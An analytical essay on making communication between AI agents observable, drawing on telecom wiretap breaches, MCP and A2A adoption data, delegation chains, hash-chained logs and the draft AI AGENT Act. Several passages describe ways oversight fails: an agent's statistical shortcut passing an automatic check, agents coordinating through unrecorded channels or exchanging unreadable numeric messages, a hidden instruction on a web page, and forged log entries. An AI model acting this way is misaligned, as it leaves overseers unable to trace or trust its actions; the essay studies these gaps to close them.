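The simplest way to limit the damage from a breach is to record less content. Investigators in Greece used copies of the switches' data, which contained no conversations, to work out who had called whom, when and for how long. That was enough to identify the tapped phones and when they were tapped. A firm can remove content from its records later, as the exchanges did with customers' names in the trading audit trail, but deletion doesn't help if a thief has already copied the file. It is therefore best to limit content from the start, which is also cheapest because there is less to store.

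Logging every use of the monitor is just as urgent, but for a different reason, which is that logs added later can't record earlier use. Engineers can add logs late without much difficulty. US carriers were setting up new log reviews within about a year of the first reports on Salt Typhoon. Vodafone could receive an auditing program in 18 days, but nobody could use it to find out who had used the interception code the year before. The logs should also be kept where an intruder in the main system can't alter them. Prevelakis and Spinellis recommend a separate monitoring computer with its own software.

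Splitting access prevents any one person or organisation from using the monitor alone. The Clipper chip's designers planned to divide each chip's key between two government agencies. Real keys are much longer, but the same method works for a single-digit key such as 7. One agency receives a random digit, say 4, and the other receives 3. Adding the two gives the key, and sums above 9 lose their first digit. An agency that holds only the 3 learns nothing about the key, because every digit from 0 to 9 remains equally likely.

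The wiretap law splits access more crudely, since police need a court order and a carrier's employee has to switch on the tap. The intruders in Greece bypassed this kind of arrangement by going directly to the code that copied calls, so nobody had to enter an order. The split is effective only if it applies where the copying or decryption takes place, which usually means designing it into the system. Organisations can add a second approval to an office procedure at any time, but changing the switch itself is a retrofit like those in earlier cases.

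Expiry dates can apply to the records or to the mandate. Short retention protects customers, but it also helped the Greek intruders, whose traces disappeared after five days. A sensible rule might be to delete the content of communications quickly and keep the logs of who used the monitor for years. Firms can shorten a retention period later, but they can't recover records they have already deleted, so if they are unsure about access logs they should start with the longer period.

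The law needs to include an expiry date for the mandate itself from the beginning. By the time a monitor is outdated, police may rely on it, suppliers may earn money from it, and legislators may have little reason to reopen the subject. But a useful monitor can also lapse because nobody found time to renew it. A compulsory review is less risky, though easier to ignore. Congress put no expiry date in the 1994 law, and according to Nextgov, the FCC last formally reviewed it in 2005.

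## How far do people and firms already depend on AI agents that talk to one another?

Whether a rule about AI agents would now come early or late depends on how much would go wrong if the agents stopped working. That can't be judged from usage figures alone, because a shop may send every parcel with the same courier and still be able to switch to another one tomorrow.

### Four signs of dependence

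Suppose a bakery chain's agent orders flour every night from a mill's agent. Four questions would show how far the chain depends on this arrangement:

1. How much work stops when the agents stop? The chain could switch them off for a day and count the loaves it fails to bake.
2. Can people still do the job? A manager may have the mill's phone number, but it is more telling how long ago anyone last ordered by hand.
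3. How many outside parties rely on the link? A mill can make special arrangements with one customer, but hardly with 500.
4. How long would a replacement take? Connecting to another mill's agent might take an hour or three months.

An agent that reads a calendar or edits a file is using a tool, not communicating with another agent. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to tools, while A2A is an open standard for connecting agents to each other.

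### Agents that use tools

Srikumar and Nguyen write that the share of tools that let agents act, rather than just read data, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. The figure comes from *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute. Stein catalogued 177,436 tools that developers had published for MCP and used a language model to sort them into those that only read data, those that analyse it, and those that change things, for example by editing a file or sending money. When people sorted a sample by hand, they agreed with the model 81% of the time.

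The percentages describe downloads, not how often agents used the tools. Stein found download counts for only 3,854 of the 19,388 software packages containing the tools, and the counts leave out tools that run on a supplier's own computers. Stein warns that the downloads may mostly show what developers are trying out. Much of the rise came from tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. The finding is good evidence that developers are giving agents more power to act, but it doesn't measure dependence, and it mostly concerns tools rather than messages between agents.

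Newer figures count actual use. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that calls to MCP tools from ChatGPT users had reached 98 times their January level by August 2026, and more than doubled in August alone. The foundation, which runs the protocol, doesn't give the January number. One request can also produce several calls, since an agent preparing someone for a meeting may check a calendar, messages, e-mail and documents. Downloads of the protocol's developer kits barely reflect this growth. *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* (Soria Parra, 2025) put them at 97 million a month, and the Agentic AI Foundation later reported just over 110 million.

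If agents stopped, programming would probably slow down most. Software tools made up 90% of the downloads in Stein's data. The share of new MCP packages that showed signs of AI help rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026, and Stein could detect only help that left a visible label. Programmers could presumably go back to writing such packages themselves, but more slowly.

People also still supervise much of this work closely. Stein cites a survey in which 68% of those who deploy agents restrict them, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person intervenes. A firm with that rule has someone who knows roughly what the agent was doing.

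MCP was still easy enough to change in July 2026, about twenty months after its release. Some servers had needed to store a user's earlier requests, but under the new design each request carries everything needed to answer it, so any available server can respond. Maintainers made this change while traffic was growing quickly, which suggests that existing use had not yet made the protocol too hard to change. However, the Agentic AI Foundation's *Model Context Protocol* page already lists 3,688 organisations that have contributed to the project, and many more presumably use it without contributing.

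### Teams of agents inside one firm

There is less evidence on teams of agents, because firms have little reason to publish what their agents send each other. The best available substitutes are three surveys by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit. Each survey had a different sponsor, and all three sponsors sell software for controlling what agents and other programs can access.

| Sponsor | Date of survey | Respondents | Selected finding |
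|---|---|---|---|
| Strata Identity | September–October 2025 | 285 | 28% can reliably trace agents' actions everywhere |
| Aembit | January 2026 | 228 | 73% expect agents to become vital within a year |
| Token Security | January 2026 | 418 | 13% let agents work fully autonomously |

In the Strata survey, 58% of organisations estimated that they had between 1 and 100 agents. That figure is weak evidence that the agents work together, since a hundred agents may each serve one employee and never exchange a message.

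In the Token Security survey, the Cloud Security Alliance found that 53% of organisations let agents act alone on low-risk tasks but have people review riskier ones, while another 24% keep a person involved in most tasks. Human review doesn't necessarily mean that people could take over if an agent failed. A manager who approves the bakery's flour order each evening may not know how to calculate it.

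In the same survey, 65% of organisations reported at least one incident involving an agent in the past year, and the Cloud Security Alliance puts the figure for operational disruption at 43%. Agents are therefore close enough to daily work to interrupt it. But the figure doesn't measure what happens when agents stop working, because an agent that deletes a database can disrupt a firm that would manage well without it.

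In the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), respondents expected AI agents to become vital within a year. This suggests that many did not yet regard agents as vital in January 2026. That year is nearly over, and no follow-up has shown whether they were right.

### Agents that deal with other organisations' agents

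More than 150 organisations supported A2A in April 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* (2026). In August, the Agentic AI Foundation again gave the number as over 150. Both figures count supporters, and a company can support a standard without sending any messages through it. Neither organisation reports the volume of traffic, which would be a much better sign of dependence.

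The foundation does describe some real uses. Huawei has made A2A the standard way for Celia, the assistant built into its operating system, to hand tasks to agents inside other companies' apps. WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, is connecting to such assistants so that a user can ask one to start a call or send a message. This arrangement could eventually involve a great many outside parties, but a user whose assistant fails can still open WeChat and call or message directly. Huawei also has some control over the arrangement, because it sets the rules for apps on its own system.

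The foundation says that firms in finance and supply chains also run A2A in production. Before there was a shared protocol, engineers had to write separate code for each pair of agents built on different frameworks. A2A should therefore make it quicker to replace one supplier's agent with another's, but A2A itself would become harder to replace as more organisations adopted it. IBM's rival protocol merged into A2A in August 2025, so organisations could still switch standards at that point.

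Consumer agents have spread faster. Meta launched Muse, which can shop, send e-mail and book travel, in the United States and Canada on 8 September 2026. Six weeks later, Zuckerberg told analysts that more than 10 million people had set it up (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). A quarter of them used it daily, and their average purchase was over $200. The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* describes earlier internal data, in which just over 3 million people gave Muse an instruction at least once a week.

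These users don't yet buy much through agents. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reports figures from Stripe, the payment company that handles purchases for Muse. Between Black Friday and Cyber Monday in 2026, agents placed $20 million of orders through Stripe, roughly 1/2,000 of the $40 billion it processed in total over the same period a year earlier. If the average order was $200, as it was for Muse, agents placed about 100,000 orders, although about 2.5 million people were using Muse every day in October. Stripe's head of economic research noted that the technology was only three months old.

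Lack of trust may be part of the reason. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle the transaction.

OpenAI's competing agents, called Dots, were limited to Pro subscribers until 2 December, when the company opened them to its cheaper Plus plan. Purchases through OpenAI's payment feature need the user's approval (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, an agent finds that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, and starts a refund request once the user approves. If the agent stopped working, the user would have to spot the lower price themselves, but could still ask the shop for a refund.

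Most of these purchases probably involve no agent on the seller's side. According to the Personal Agent Protocol's *An open protocol for every company and every personal agent*, usually either a company blocks an agent, or the agent signs in as the customer and can do anything the customer can. An agent signed in this way looks like a person to the shop's computers.

The protocol would let the two sides agree on something in between. PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) lists Walmart, Shopify and Stripe among the other companies developing it. The first draft appeared only on 9 October 2026, according to poppy.md's *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026). Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, expects adoption to be uneven because some businesses don't want to give up their direct relationship with customers.

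### What firms can trace today

A Cloud Security Alliance (2026) survey is the usual source for how poorly firms can trace their agents. It found that 28% of organisations could reliably trace an agent's actions "to a human or system across all environments", based on answers from 285 IT and security professionals, about 80 of whom said they could. Strata, which sells identity software to firms worried about this problem, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

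The wording can both overstate and understate how well firms trace actions. A firm that can trace an action only to a scheduling program is counted as able to trace it, so fewer than 28% may be able to name the person responsible. But a firm is counted as unable if it can trace everything except what happens in one rented data centre. The answers are also more than a year old, and firms may have improved since.

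The survey results also suggest a reason for the difficulty. Among respondents, 44% used or planned to use static API keys (fixed codes that a program presents to gain access) for their agents, and 43% used or planned to use usernames and passwords. If two agents and an employee share one login, the log shows the same account for all three, so nobody can tell from it which of them deleted a file. This is consistent with the Aembit survey, in which 68% of organisations could not clearly tell agents' actions from people's.

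Independent research is no more encouraging than the sponsored survey, whose gloomy findings could reflect the sponsor's interest. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on how people authorise agents. They argue that an important action should be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated, and be open to challenge afterwards. Few documented deployments reliably meet all three conditions from beginning to end. Even well-resourced developers have added monitoring late. OpenAI, for example, widened the monitoring of its own training runs only after its agents were in use.

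### What overseeing an agent takes in practice

Oversight requires more than knowing which agent acted. *The Oversight Fallacy*, published in July 2026 by Passi and Singh of the research institute Data & Society, describes a computational biology laboratory where scientists test how well coding agents do ordinary laboratory work. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all.

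The agent's answer still passed the laboratory's automatic check. If three flies have average speeds of 8, 10 and 12, the group's average is 10. An agent that reported only the second fly's speed would be right by luck, since reporting the first fly's speed would give an answer a fifth too low. The scientists discovered the shortcut only by examining the record they had kept of the agent's steps.

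In another task, the agent had to label when a walking fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. One programming language numbers video frames from zero and another from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one frame. The program still runs without an error message, and the graph still looks plausible. To guard against larger mistakes, the lead researcher plotted the left and right legs, which should move alternately. Only someone who knew how flies walk would have thought of this quick check.

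Passi and Singh conclude that people who oversee agents need to understand what the system can do, see what it is doing, control its limits and intervene in time. They find that developers tend to provide ways to intervene, such as a pause button, but neglect the understanding and visibility people need to know when to use them.

Checking agents' work is harder when they work in teams. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five agents worked out which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words. Checking them at an ordinary reading speed would take about half an hour, probably longer than looking up the answer.

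Giving the agent better instructions beforehand can prevent some errors. In one small experiment at the laboratory, an agent did slightly better with detailed instructions, but the run was more expensive, and the scientists had to know the method well enough to write it down. This is one laboratory, and its staff were experts looking for mistakes, so an office that uses agents to save time would probably catch fewer.

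### Which uses are load-bearing

Some software firms probably already depend on agents for programming. The evidence is indirect, because nobody has published what happens to such a firm's output during a long outage, but agents now help with most new packages in at least one part of the industry. Most of this is tool use, so it isn't evidence that firms also depend on communication between agents.

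A few banks or manufacturers that run teams of agents every day may depend on them. If so, adding oversight late should be less of a problem for them than it was for the stock exchanges or telephone companies. A firm that owns all the agents in a team can add records without a competitor's agreement, much as banks can monitor encrypted traffic on their own servers.

People and firms do not yet appear to depend on communication between different organisations' agents. The consumer uses are small or have an obvious fallback, and the protocol that Meta and its partners are developing is a draft. This is less certain in finance and supply chains, because the published accounts don't include traffic or the cost of an outage. For most uses, organisations could still agree on common records before they depend on this communication.

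That may not remain true for long, given how quickly tool calls grew in 2026. Fallbacks can also disappear without affecting adoption figures. Passi and Singh warn that people become complacent about agents that usually work. A bakery whose agent had ordered correctly for two years might no longer have anyone who knew how much flour to buy. If the mill had also stopped answering its phone, the bakery would depend on the link between them, even if it carried no more orders than before.

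## What would have to be recorded to make communication between agents observable?

Suppose Ana asks her assistant, an AI agent run by firm A, to book two nights in Porto for no more than €400. The assistant hires firm B's AI travel agent, which finds a room for €360 and pays for it through firm C's payment agent. Ana receives the booking, but her bank statement shows two charges of €360.

The assistant may have ordered the room twice, the travel agent may have sent the payment request twice, or the payment agent may have charged twice for one request. Every firm has records, but each sees only part of what happened:

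| Party | What its records show | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A | Ana's request and limit, one task given to firm B, the reply "completed" | Any payment |
| Firm B | The task, the hotel search, its messages to firm C | What firm C did with each message |
| Firm C | Two charges of €360 to firm B's customer | Ana's request, her limit, firm A's task |
| Ana's bank | Two charges of €360 from firm C | The reason for either |

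Firm A identifies the job by a task number, and firm C identifies the charges by two payment numbers. Only firm B's log connects these numbers, much as a broker in the middle of a share order may hold the only link between its two ends. If firm B has deleted its log, nobody can match the other firms' records. Even if the log exists, the other firms have little reason to trust it, because firm B is also one of the suspects.

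### Watching, logging and proving

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) divides the ways of observing agents into identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An agent identifier would let firm C see which agent is asking for money. Real-time monitoring could hold the second payment until someone approved it. Activity logs, which record some of an agent's inputs and outputs, would let an investigator work out later why there were two payments.

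A firm can monitor its agents without keeping logs. Chan and colleagues compare this to a messaging app whose filter deletes harmful messages without keeping a copy of the chat. Some cloud providers have offered business customers language models with no logging, as long as an automatic check for abuse stayed on. A firm that monitors without logs might stop many bad payments but later be unable to explain one that got through.

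Chan and colleagues focus on the company that runs an agent, because it can already see everything the agent receives and sends. In the booking, three companies run agents and none sees the whole exchange, so each could keep a complete log of its own agent without making the exchange observable.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter test, in which an auditor must be able to establish what happened, in what context, whether it broke a rule, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. Context includes retries, approvals and hand-offs, which current tools seldom record as separate events. Context matters most for Ana, because a log that lists two payments without noting that one was a retry looks just like the log of a customer who wanted two rooms.

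They also prove that if a rule depends on a detail nobody recorded, no quantity of other records can show whether an agent followed it. If Ana's €400 limit never reached firm C, nobody could tell from firm C's log that the second payment broke the limit, even if the log held every byte of both payments. The choice of fields therefore deserves more early attention than the volume of logging, which a firm can increase later.

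### The parts of a usable record

An agent identifier has to identify one agent and whoever is responsible for it. Many firms give their agents static keys, which can't do this. Surapani and colleagues explain that the receiving computer can't distinguish the intended agent from an intruder who has copied the key. A better identifier names the running copy of the agent, the firm that operates it, the person or process it acts for, the tools it may use and the date its authority ends. If the agent also signs each message with a private key, firm C can check that the message came from a holder of that key and that nobody altered it in transit.

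Knowing who is asking doesn't establish what they may do, so the record also needs a delegation chain. At each hand-off, the sender attaches a signed statement of what the next agent is allowed to do, and no statement may grant more than the one before it:

1. Ana allows the assistant to spend up to €400 on one stay in Porto.
2. The assistant allows the travel agent to book one room on Ana's dates for up to €400.
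3. The travel agent allows the payment agent to make one payment of €360 to the hotel.

Firm C's software can check the signatures and the limits before it pays. It also has to keep a record of what it has already paid, because each €360 payment is within the limit but the two together exceed it. Surapani and colleagues find a similar gap for information. None of the mechanisms they reviewed limits what an agent may learn by combining individually permitted queries.

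The hardest part is the start of the chain, where software has to turn Ana's sentence into limits that other software can enforce. Ordinary permissions cover broad abilities such as sending e-mail or reading files, and there is no widely adopted vocabulary for the purpose of a task. A signature also proves only that someone's key was used to approve a step, not that Ana understood what the step would lead to. Surapani and colleagues doubt that more cryptography could prove that she did.

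A shared trace number makes the records easy to find. The assistant's software creates a long random number when Ana makes her request, and each agent copies it into every message about the job. An investigator can then ask all three firms for everything filed under that number. W3C's *Trace Context* already defines a standard format for passing such numbers between web services. *Tracing Remote Agents*, part of the instructions for the agent-building toolkit AG2, says that without a shared number, developers have to match each service's logs by hand. The number alone doesn't prove which messages belong to the job, since any agent can omit it or copy it into an unrelated message.

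The firms' clocks also have to agree, as they do in share trading. If firm B's clock were two seconds fast, its log could show the travel agent repeating its request after firm C confirmed the first payment, when the agent had actually repeated it before the confirmation.

Agents can rely less on clocks by listing, in each message, the earlier messages they are acting on. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) builds its record around such citations, which show the order of events and each agent's stated reason for acting. A careless or dishonest agent can leave a citation out, so synchronised clocks are still a useful check.

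### How a log reveals tampering

Firm B could edit its log after Ana complains. Hash chaining makes such edits detectable with the same kind of fingerprints as the public certificate logs, but links the entries one after another:

1. Software calculates a fingerprint from the first entry.
2. For each later entry, it calculates a new fingerprint from that entry and the previous fingerprint together.
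3. At regular intervals, it sends the latest fingerprint to someone outside the firm.

A toy version multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the new entry and keeps the remainder after division by 97. If the entries are 400, 360 and 360, the fingerprints are 12, 56 and 73. If firm B later changes the first 360 to 350, the fingerprints become 12, 46 and 3. Anyone who kept the 73 can tell that an entry has changed. Firm B could easily find a false entry that still gave 73 under this toy rule, but nobody knows a practical way to do so with the functions that real systems use.

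Nian and colleagues rank logs by how well they resist tampering. Ordinary files that anyone with access can edit rank lowest, followed by files that only accept additions, then hash-chained logs. Logs with digital signatures rank highest, and outsiders can verify them without relying on the firm's own system. None of these methods reveals an event that the firm never recorded. To find one, an investigator needs the other party's record, such as firm C's signed receipt for the second request.

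### Who may read it

A complete record of Ana's trip shows where she will sleep, what she can afford and which firms she uses. Chan and colleagues suggest varying how many records each reader can see, and in how much detail. A regulator might get statistics by default, and names only after showing a compelling need.

Some restrictions have to apply during the transaction as well as after it. If the travel agent knows that Ana would pay €400 and firm B earns a commission, the agent has a reason to find her a room for €399. Firm C needs to know that a payment is within the limit, but ideally the travel agent would not know the limit. Cryptographers can prove that a payment is within a limit without revealing the limit, but Surapani and colleagues still list private proofs of delegation among the open problems.

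With all these parts in place, the three firms' records would fit together under one trace number:

| Time | Signed by | Event | Permission | Acting on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:58:10 | Firm A's assistant | 1. Hires the travel agent | One room, up to €400 | Ana's request |
| 10:00:00 | Firm B's travel agent | 2. Requests payment of €360 | One payment of €360 | Event 1 |
| 10:00:03 | Firm B's travel agent | 3. Repeats the request, having had no reply | Same payment | Event 2 |
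| 10:00:04 | Firm C's payment agent | 4. Charges €360 | Same payment | Event 2 |
| 10:00:06 | Firm C's payment agent | 5. Charges €360 again | None left | Event 3 |

The assistant did nothing wrong. The travel agent repeated its request too soon, and the payment agent treated the repeat as a new request, although the permission covered only one payment. If either had acted differently, Ana would have paid once. She can claim her €360 back without waiting for the firms to agree on what happened, and each firm knows what to fix.

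### Do better records lead to better answers?

Du and Chen tested whether a record of this kind helps assign responsibility. They gave school mathematics problems to a team of language-model agents with a planner, three solvers, an aggregator to combine the answers, and a verifier. They introduced faults, worked out from the causes of each failure which agents were responsible, and checked the result by replaying the run. They then measured how far each method's assignment of responsibility was from the correct one, with zero as a perfect score.

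An AI judge that read the whole log had an average error of 0.589. Audita, which combines signed and cited messages with replays and a list of each agent's duties, had an error of 0.159 without the correct answers to the problems and 0.170 with them. In 95% to 98% of the failures, a solver and the aggregator shared responsibility, as the travel and payment agents do in Ana's case, so a judge that has to name one culprit can't be fully right about them.

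The comparison somewhat favors Audita because Du and Chen count an agent as responsible only if it broke one of its duties, and Audita applies the same principle. Without the duties, its error rises to 0.408. An older method, which divides credit among the members of a team, scored 0.223 in the main test and beat Audita when the agents ran on the smallest model. On 184 existing logs that nobody could replay or verify, Audita named the right agent 41% of the time, no better than the AI judges. Most of its advantage therefore seems to come from better evidence and clear duties rather than from better analysis of ordinary logs.

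The test of forged records is more directly relevant to disputes between firms. Du and Chen added false entries to two copies of the same record, one signed and one unsigned. The forgeries in the unsigned copy led to an innocent party being blamed in all 450 attempts. Those in the signed copy had no effect, because the software discarded every entry that failed verification. The result is unsurprising, since signatures are designed to prevent this, but it shows that firms can't rely on an unsigned log when money is at stake.

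AI judges also blame too readily. They named a culprit in all 300 simulated robot accidents in which nobody was at fault, although their instructions allowed the answer "none". All of Du and Chen's evidence comes from simulations, and their guarantees assume that nobody steals a signing key.

If nobody kept a record of the agents' communication, investigators can reconstruct only part of it later. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides faint statistical patterns in each agent's choice of words, so that an auditor with the right key can later tell which agent wrote what. In teams of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. In a harder test with all the agents' names removed, it attributed only 22% to 24% correctly, compared with at most about 4% for other methods. The firms would also have had to install it before the agents wrote anything, so it doesn't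 remove the need to prepare early.

### What the current standards provide

The A2A protocol supplies the first link. Version 1.0, fixed in March 2026, gives the hiring side a card describing the other agent, a task number and progress updates (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). It assumes that the other agent's tools, memory and plan stay hidden. Firm A can therefore learn that its task is complete, but the protocol doesn't show that the travel agent hired firm C.

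This secrecy is deliberate, since few firms would let a stranger's agent inspect their systems, but it means that an observable chain depends on what each firm chooses to pass on. Guidance for A2A from 2025, before version 1.0, recommends but does not require that agents pass on trace numbers. It also keeps the identity of users and client programs out of the messages and leaves it to the web connection that carries them. Firm C would then know who had connected to it, but not necessarily who had started the job.

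*A2A Extensions* (Stephens, Bu and colleagues, 2025) describes an optional addition that makes an agent return a list of the tools and other agents it has called. If the travel agent and the payment agent both supported it, firm C's list would appear inside firm B's, and firm A could see the whole job. If firm C didn't support it, the list would end with the call to firm C.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, moved in the same direction in July 2026. Its list of changes (Model Context Protocol, 2026) specifies where to put a trace number in a request and recommends that programs identify themselves each time. The underlying proposal fixes the field names for developers who pass on a trace, but doesn't require anyone to do so. Shared names are still valuable because if one firm called the field "trace" and another called it "job", their software would lose the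 connection even though both had recorded it.

The July revision also began to retire MCP's own logging feature and directed developers to OpenTelemetry, a widely used set of open tools and formats for recording what software does. OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI give standard names to events such as calling a model, running a tool or starting an agent. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, notes that the conventions were still marked as in development on 21 August and had no official release, so the names may change. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the main monitoring products can already read them.

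These standards cover the trace number fairly well and the agent identifier in part, but they don't provide a common delegation chain. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) notes that neither A2A nor MCP specifies what happens when an agent needs authority it doesn't have. The standards also don't require tamper-evident logs or specify who may read them.

Surapani and colleagues find that the available methods for tracing actions, withdrawing permissions and protecting logs work well within one organisation but fail between organisations. They rely on someone being in charge of all the records, and nobody is in charge of the combined records of firms A, B and C.

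Fixing each gap separately can create new problems. A proposal from Kube Agentic Networking, a group that works on running agents with the server software Kubernetes, would send the identifier of the person who delegated the task along with the trace, in a field called baggage that software copies from one service to the next. The Agentic AI Foundation warns that baggage is passed further than people expect and advises keeping anything sensitive out of it. The identifier might be acceptable there if it means nothing to outsiders, but not if it is Ana's e-mail address.

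Adding a trace number takes little technical work. In the W3C format it is 55 characters long, and common toolkits can insert it automatically. But firms may still ignore an optional field that mainly helps others, as most large web hosts ignored QUIC's optional signal for measuring delay. Firm B gains little from helping firm A prove that firm B was at fault.

### What the records cost

Storage costs depend mainly on whether a firm keeps each message in full or only a description of it. The Agentic AI Foundation says that a single job can involve hundreds of thousands of tokens, the pieces of words that language models process. At about four characters each, 300,000 tokens take up 1.2 megabytes. If the job has 50 steps and a short description of each takes 600 bytes, the descriptions total 30 kilobytes. A firm running a million such jobs a day would store 1.2 terabytes of full messages daily,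 or 30 gigabytes of descriptions.

The foundation recommends storing descriptions by default, and full content only for a sample of jobs, for failures and for debugging. It also suggests keeping a short list of the documents and tools that the agent had available, and removing private details before the records leave the firm's systems. This is much cheaper and safer than storing all content, but a firm may not recognise a failure until a customer complains, and by then it may have discarded the message that would have explained it.

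Checking each action before it happens adds very little delay. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a program that inspects an agent's tool calls, blocks some, sends others to a person, and writes a signed, hash-chained record of every decision. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and less than 24 milliseconds in 99% of cases, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Its records identify the agent that made each call but not the full chain behind it, which is the gap that matters most to Ana.

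False alarms are likely to be a bigger problem than the delay. Aegis stopped all 48 attacks in a prepared test, but it also blocked 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. If a booking takes ten calls and each has the same independent chance of a false alarm, about one booking in nine would be interrupted needlessly. Someone has to deal with each interruption, and people who see many false alarms start approving requests without reading them.

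Most jobs produce records too long for a person to read in full. At 240 words a minute, reading 300,000 tokens would take nearly 16 hours. The Agentic AI Foundation suggests sending people only the jobs that affected the outside world, cost a lot, involved repeated attempts or changed an agent's permissions, with a one-page summary of each. Ana's booking would qualify because it includes a payment and a retry. Checking only whether the result was correct would miss some problems. The foundation cites a study of coding agents in which 10.7% of successful runs succeeded partly by luck, for instance after blind retries or without checking the result.

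Software can do much of the first sorting. A rule that flags two equal payments under one trace number costs almost nothing to run and would have caught the error in Ana's case. Judging whether an agent understood its instructions takes another language model, which is expensive to run on every step.

Such checks can be made to need much less computing. Anthropic cut the computing overhead of its classifiers from about 23% to about 1%. According to the company's paper *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the light first check needs so little computing because it uses signals the model has already computed while answering. These classifiers look for dangerous content in a model's outputs, which is a different task from checking whether a payment matches a permission, so the 1% may not carry over. Firm C also couldn't copy the method directly, because it has no access to the internal signals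 of firm B's model.

### What a log can't show

Even the completed record doesn't explain why the travel agent waited only three seconds. Its developers may have set the limit too low, the model may have misread a message, or someone may have hidden an instruction on the hotel's web page. A list of what the agent had read would help distinguish these explanations. The agent's own account is weaker evidence, and the Agentic AI Foundation advises firms to base their summaries on the recorded events instead.

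Agents can also influence each other outside the recorded messages, for example by editing a file that both can read. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination in their simulation to unrecorded channels, their method failed to attribute part of the responsibility, 0.157 on their scale. It assigned some of the responsible agents less blame than they deserved, but didn't shift the difference to innocent agents.

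A more serious problem would arise if agents stopped writing to each other in words. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, computes with those, and converts the result back into text. Two agents could skip the conversion and exchange the numbers directly. Researchers have already built experimental systems that do this. In *Cache-to-Cache* (2025), Fu and colleagues passed one model's stored internal state to another. In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), Zou and colleagues had teams of agents work together in a similar way. Both groups reported more accurate answers and less delay than when the models exchanged text.

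A firm could still log, sign and hash-chain these messages, but nobody could read them. To find out what a message meant, an investigator would need the exact model that received it, or a second program to translate it into words, and the translation might leave out the part that mattered. The messages would also take up much more storage. A 50-word message is about 300 bytes as text, but more than 500 kilobytes if a model represents each of its roughly 65 tokens as 4,096 two-byte numbers.

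Today's records are readable largely because text happens to be the easiest thing for different models to exchange. If firms come to rely on a faster numerical method, providing readable records later will mean slowing down their systems or retrofitting translators. Firms that know beforehand that certain messages have to stay readable can design their systems accordingly.

This is less urgent for agents that belong to different firms. A model generally can't use another model's internal numbers until someone trains a converter for that pair, and firms change their models often. Numerical exchange is therefore likely to spread first among agents inside one company, where outsiders already see least. The protocols would not stop it from spreading between firms, because an A2A message can contain raw data as well as text. But even if firms B and C adopted it, they could keep the amount, the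 recipient and the permission in readable fields, which would be enough to detect Ana's second payment.

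## When should records of agent communication be required?

Explaining Ana's double charge would require linked, signed records from three firms. None of the main laws and standards programmes on AI agents in late 2026 would make all three keep such records, though a bill in the US Senate comes fairly close.

### What current rules would make agents record

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, published a draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July. It would let people use an agent of their choice on any online platform with more than 50 million US customers. Providers of these agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine says the bill is pending before the Senate Commerce Committee.

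The U.S. Senate's draft *AI AGENT Act of 2026* would require an agent to keep real-time records of what it does for a user and show them to the user on request. An agent could pass its authority to another company's agent only with the user's express, specific and revocable permission, and the second agent would owe the user the same duties. If the Act covered Ana's assistant, the travel agent and the payment agent would also have to keep records, which neither A2A nor MCP requires.

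The three sets of records might still not match, because the draft doesn't itself require a shared trace number or signatures. It gives NIST 180 days to identify or write standards for delegation and auditable records, among other things. Users could also tell an agent to delete its records. That protects Ana's privacy, but a dishonest customer could place an order, delete the record and deny having asked for anything.

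Even complete records wouldn't settle who owes Ana her €360. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't allocate losses when an agent exceeds its authority, for example by booking a far more expensive hotel than the user expected. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds gaps in liability for harm caused by agents, especially in the liability of model developers.

In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Rutgers law professor Goodman (2026) objects that the bill depends on technology that doesn't exist yet. She thinks reliable records should show what an agent did and why, but models can't yet give a dependable account of their reasoning. When many agents interact, investigators can't trace a bad outcome to the ones responsible. She doesn't think this defeats the bill, because requiring records before the technology is ready can force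 technical progress if a capable institution backs the requirement. Her doubts about the FTC are harder to answer. The Supreme Court ruled in 2026 that the president may dismiss the commissioners of independent agencies, and Goodman thinks the bill may depend on more independence than the FTC now has, particularly in running the register.

The objection about reasons is weaker against the draft, which would require only records of actions. A firm can record that its agent charged €360 at a certain time without knowing anything about the model's reasoning. Du and Chen's simulations suggest that signed, linked records and clear duties would help considerably with tracing but not solve the problem completely.

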